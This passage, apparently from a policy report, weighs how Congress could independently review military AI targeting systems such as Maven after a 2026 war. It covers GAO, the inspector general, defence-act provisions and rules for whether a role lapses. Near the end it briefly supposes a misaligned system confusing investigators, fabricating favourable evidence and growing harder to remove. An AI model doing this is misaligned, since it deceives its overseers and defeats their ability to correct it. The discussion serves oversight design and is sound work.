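The public can also see less of its work. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy. POGO has already put an archive of them online.

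Congress has historically used the Pentagon's weapons testing reports when deciding what to fund, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law still entitles Congress to an unclassified version, but voters and outside experts would have trouble checking an inquiry if they could not read its findings.

GAO has the advantage of working for Congress, and its auditors exposed the weak evidence behind the Patriot's success rate. They are good at tracing claims back to the records, but they depend heavily on what an agency has kept. The Pentagon can also limit who reads their work. Earlier in 2026, officials blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years. Congress may narrow GAO's work too. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft defence act for 2027,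 would repeal the requirement for GAO to review missile defence programmes.

The Defense Department's inspector general can investigate from inside, but the office's 2022 review of Maven examined how contracts were monitored. An inquiry into wartime targeting would need operational plans and sensitive intelligence. By law, the Secretary of Defense may stop an inspector general's inquiry that involves such material if he considers this necessary for national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress.

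A commission created by Congress would be the best body to lead the inquiry. It could hire its own statisticians and weapons specialists and borrow auditors from GAO. Congress has set up such commissions before, and the Senate's draft would extend two of them, the Afghanistan War Commission and the National Defense Strategy Commission. But a commission takes time to set up, and members chosen by rival parties may bargain over the findings. It would also begin without records, so another agency would have to start preserving them long before then.

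### What the defence acts require

President Trump signed Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act sets defence policy and approves spending, and LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reports that it also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. An inquiry could take its definitions of accuracy and error from this framework, so that nobody could choose them to suit the results.

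The same act requires a steering committee on advanced AI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as top military leaders. These leaders may write useful policy, but they also command the forces that rely on these systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further, requiring the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, which calls for operators to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

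The committee would have the testing office check whether these systems work against "adaptive adversaries", in the same year that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The 2026 act already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

The House passed its own bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House committee's version would also extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). This could matter for Maven, which only recommends targets.

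A bill by Senator Adam Schiff comes closest to what an inquiry needs. It would require the Pentagon to keep records of decisions and target selection for review after an engagement, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

These were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed in July, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add safeguards to the act.

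None of these provisions requires an independent inquiry into how an AI system performed in a war. A repository of incidents would not replace one, because it would contain only the failures somebody had noticed. In the example of the 400 strikes, it would omit the 80 mistakes that the system recorded as valid hits. Records of target selection would be more useful, provided someone outside the targeting staff held a copy.

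Officials are already drawing lessons from the war. On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, told senators that the directive on autonomous weapons needed updating partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon was also asking to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael may have learned the right lessons, but an inquiry that began after the rules and budgets had changed could do little more than defend or criticise those changes.

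### Should the role continue or lapse?

An inquiry may end without a clear answer, especially if investigators could reach few of the sites. Whether the AI keeps its role then depends on a rule that Congress can set in advance. Under a continuation rule, the AI keeps its role unless the inquiry finds against it, while under an expiry rule the role ends on a fixed date unless the inquiry supports renewal. Maven, as a program of record, has something close to a continuation rule.

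If a system's authority continues by default, a slow or inconclusive inquiry won't take a useful system out of service. An Air Force general cited by The Washington Institute said AI gets threat warnings to aircrews much faster. If a commission missed its deadline and the system's authority lapsed while Iran was still firing at American aircraft, crews could lose those warnings. Targeting staff would also have to return to slower methods, perhaps after the military had reassigned the people who knew those methods.

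The main drawback of keeping the AI in use by default is that missing evidence helps it. A service or contractor that wants to keep the AI has little reason to preserve records that might count against it. A misaligned system could stay in use by confusing investigators, without persuading them that it had done well.

An expiry rule gives the service and the contractor a reason to keep good records and admit inspectors. But it also gives them and a misaligned system a stronger motive to fabricate favourable evidence. Opponents could also end the role by delaying the inquiry.

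To compare the two rules, let p be the chance, after an inconclusive inquiry, that the system ought to lose its role. Let K be the harm from wrongly keeping it and L the harm from wrongly losing it. Expiry has the lower expected harm when pK is greater than (1 − p)L, or p is greater than L/(K + L). If wrongly keeping the system would do four times as much harm as wrongly losing it, expiry is better whenever p is above 20%. If forces are under attack and wrongly losing the system would do four times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, expiry is better only when p is above 80%. The same evidence could therefore justify keeping a system during a war and letting its role lapse afterwards.

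K is particularly hard to estimate for a system that may be misaligned, because such a system could become harder to remove as it gained authority. A government that ends a role by mistake can restore it if it has kept the model and the staff, but it cannot undo aircrew deaths that a warning would have prevented.

Congress could set different rules for the system's different functions. Warnings to pilots could continue unless an inquiry found them unreliable. The authority to propose targets could expire a year after the fighting ended, with a limited number of short extensions if a named official certified that forces were still under threat. The system's role in assessing its own strikes could end as soon as other assessors were available, since commanders would lose little. To make expiry practical, the military would have to keep some planners trained to work without the AI, and pay for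 them throughout the war.
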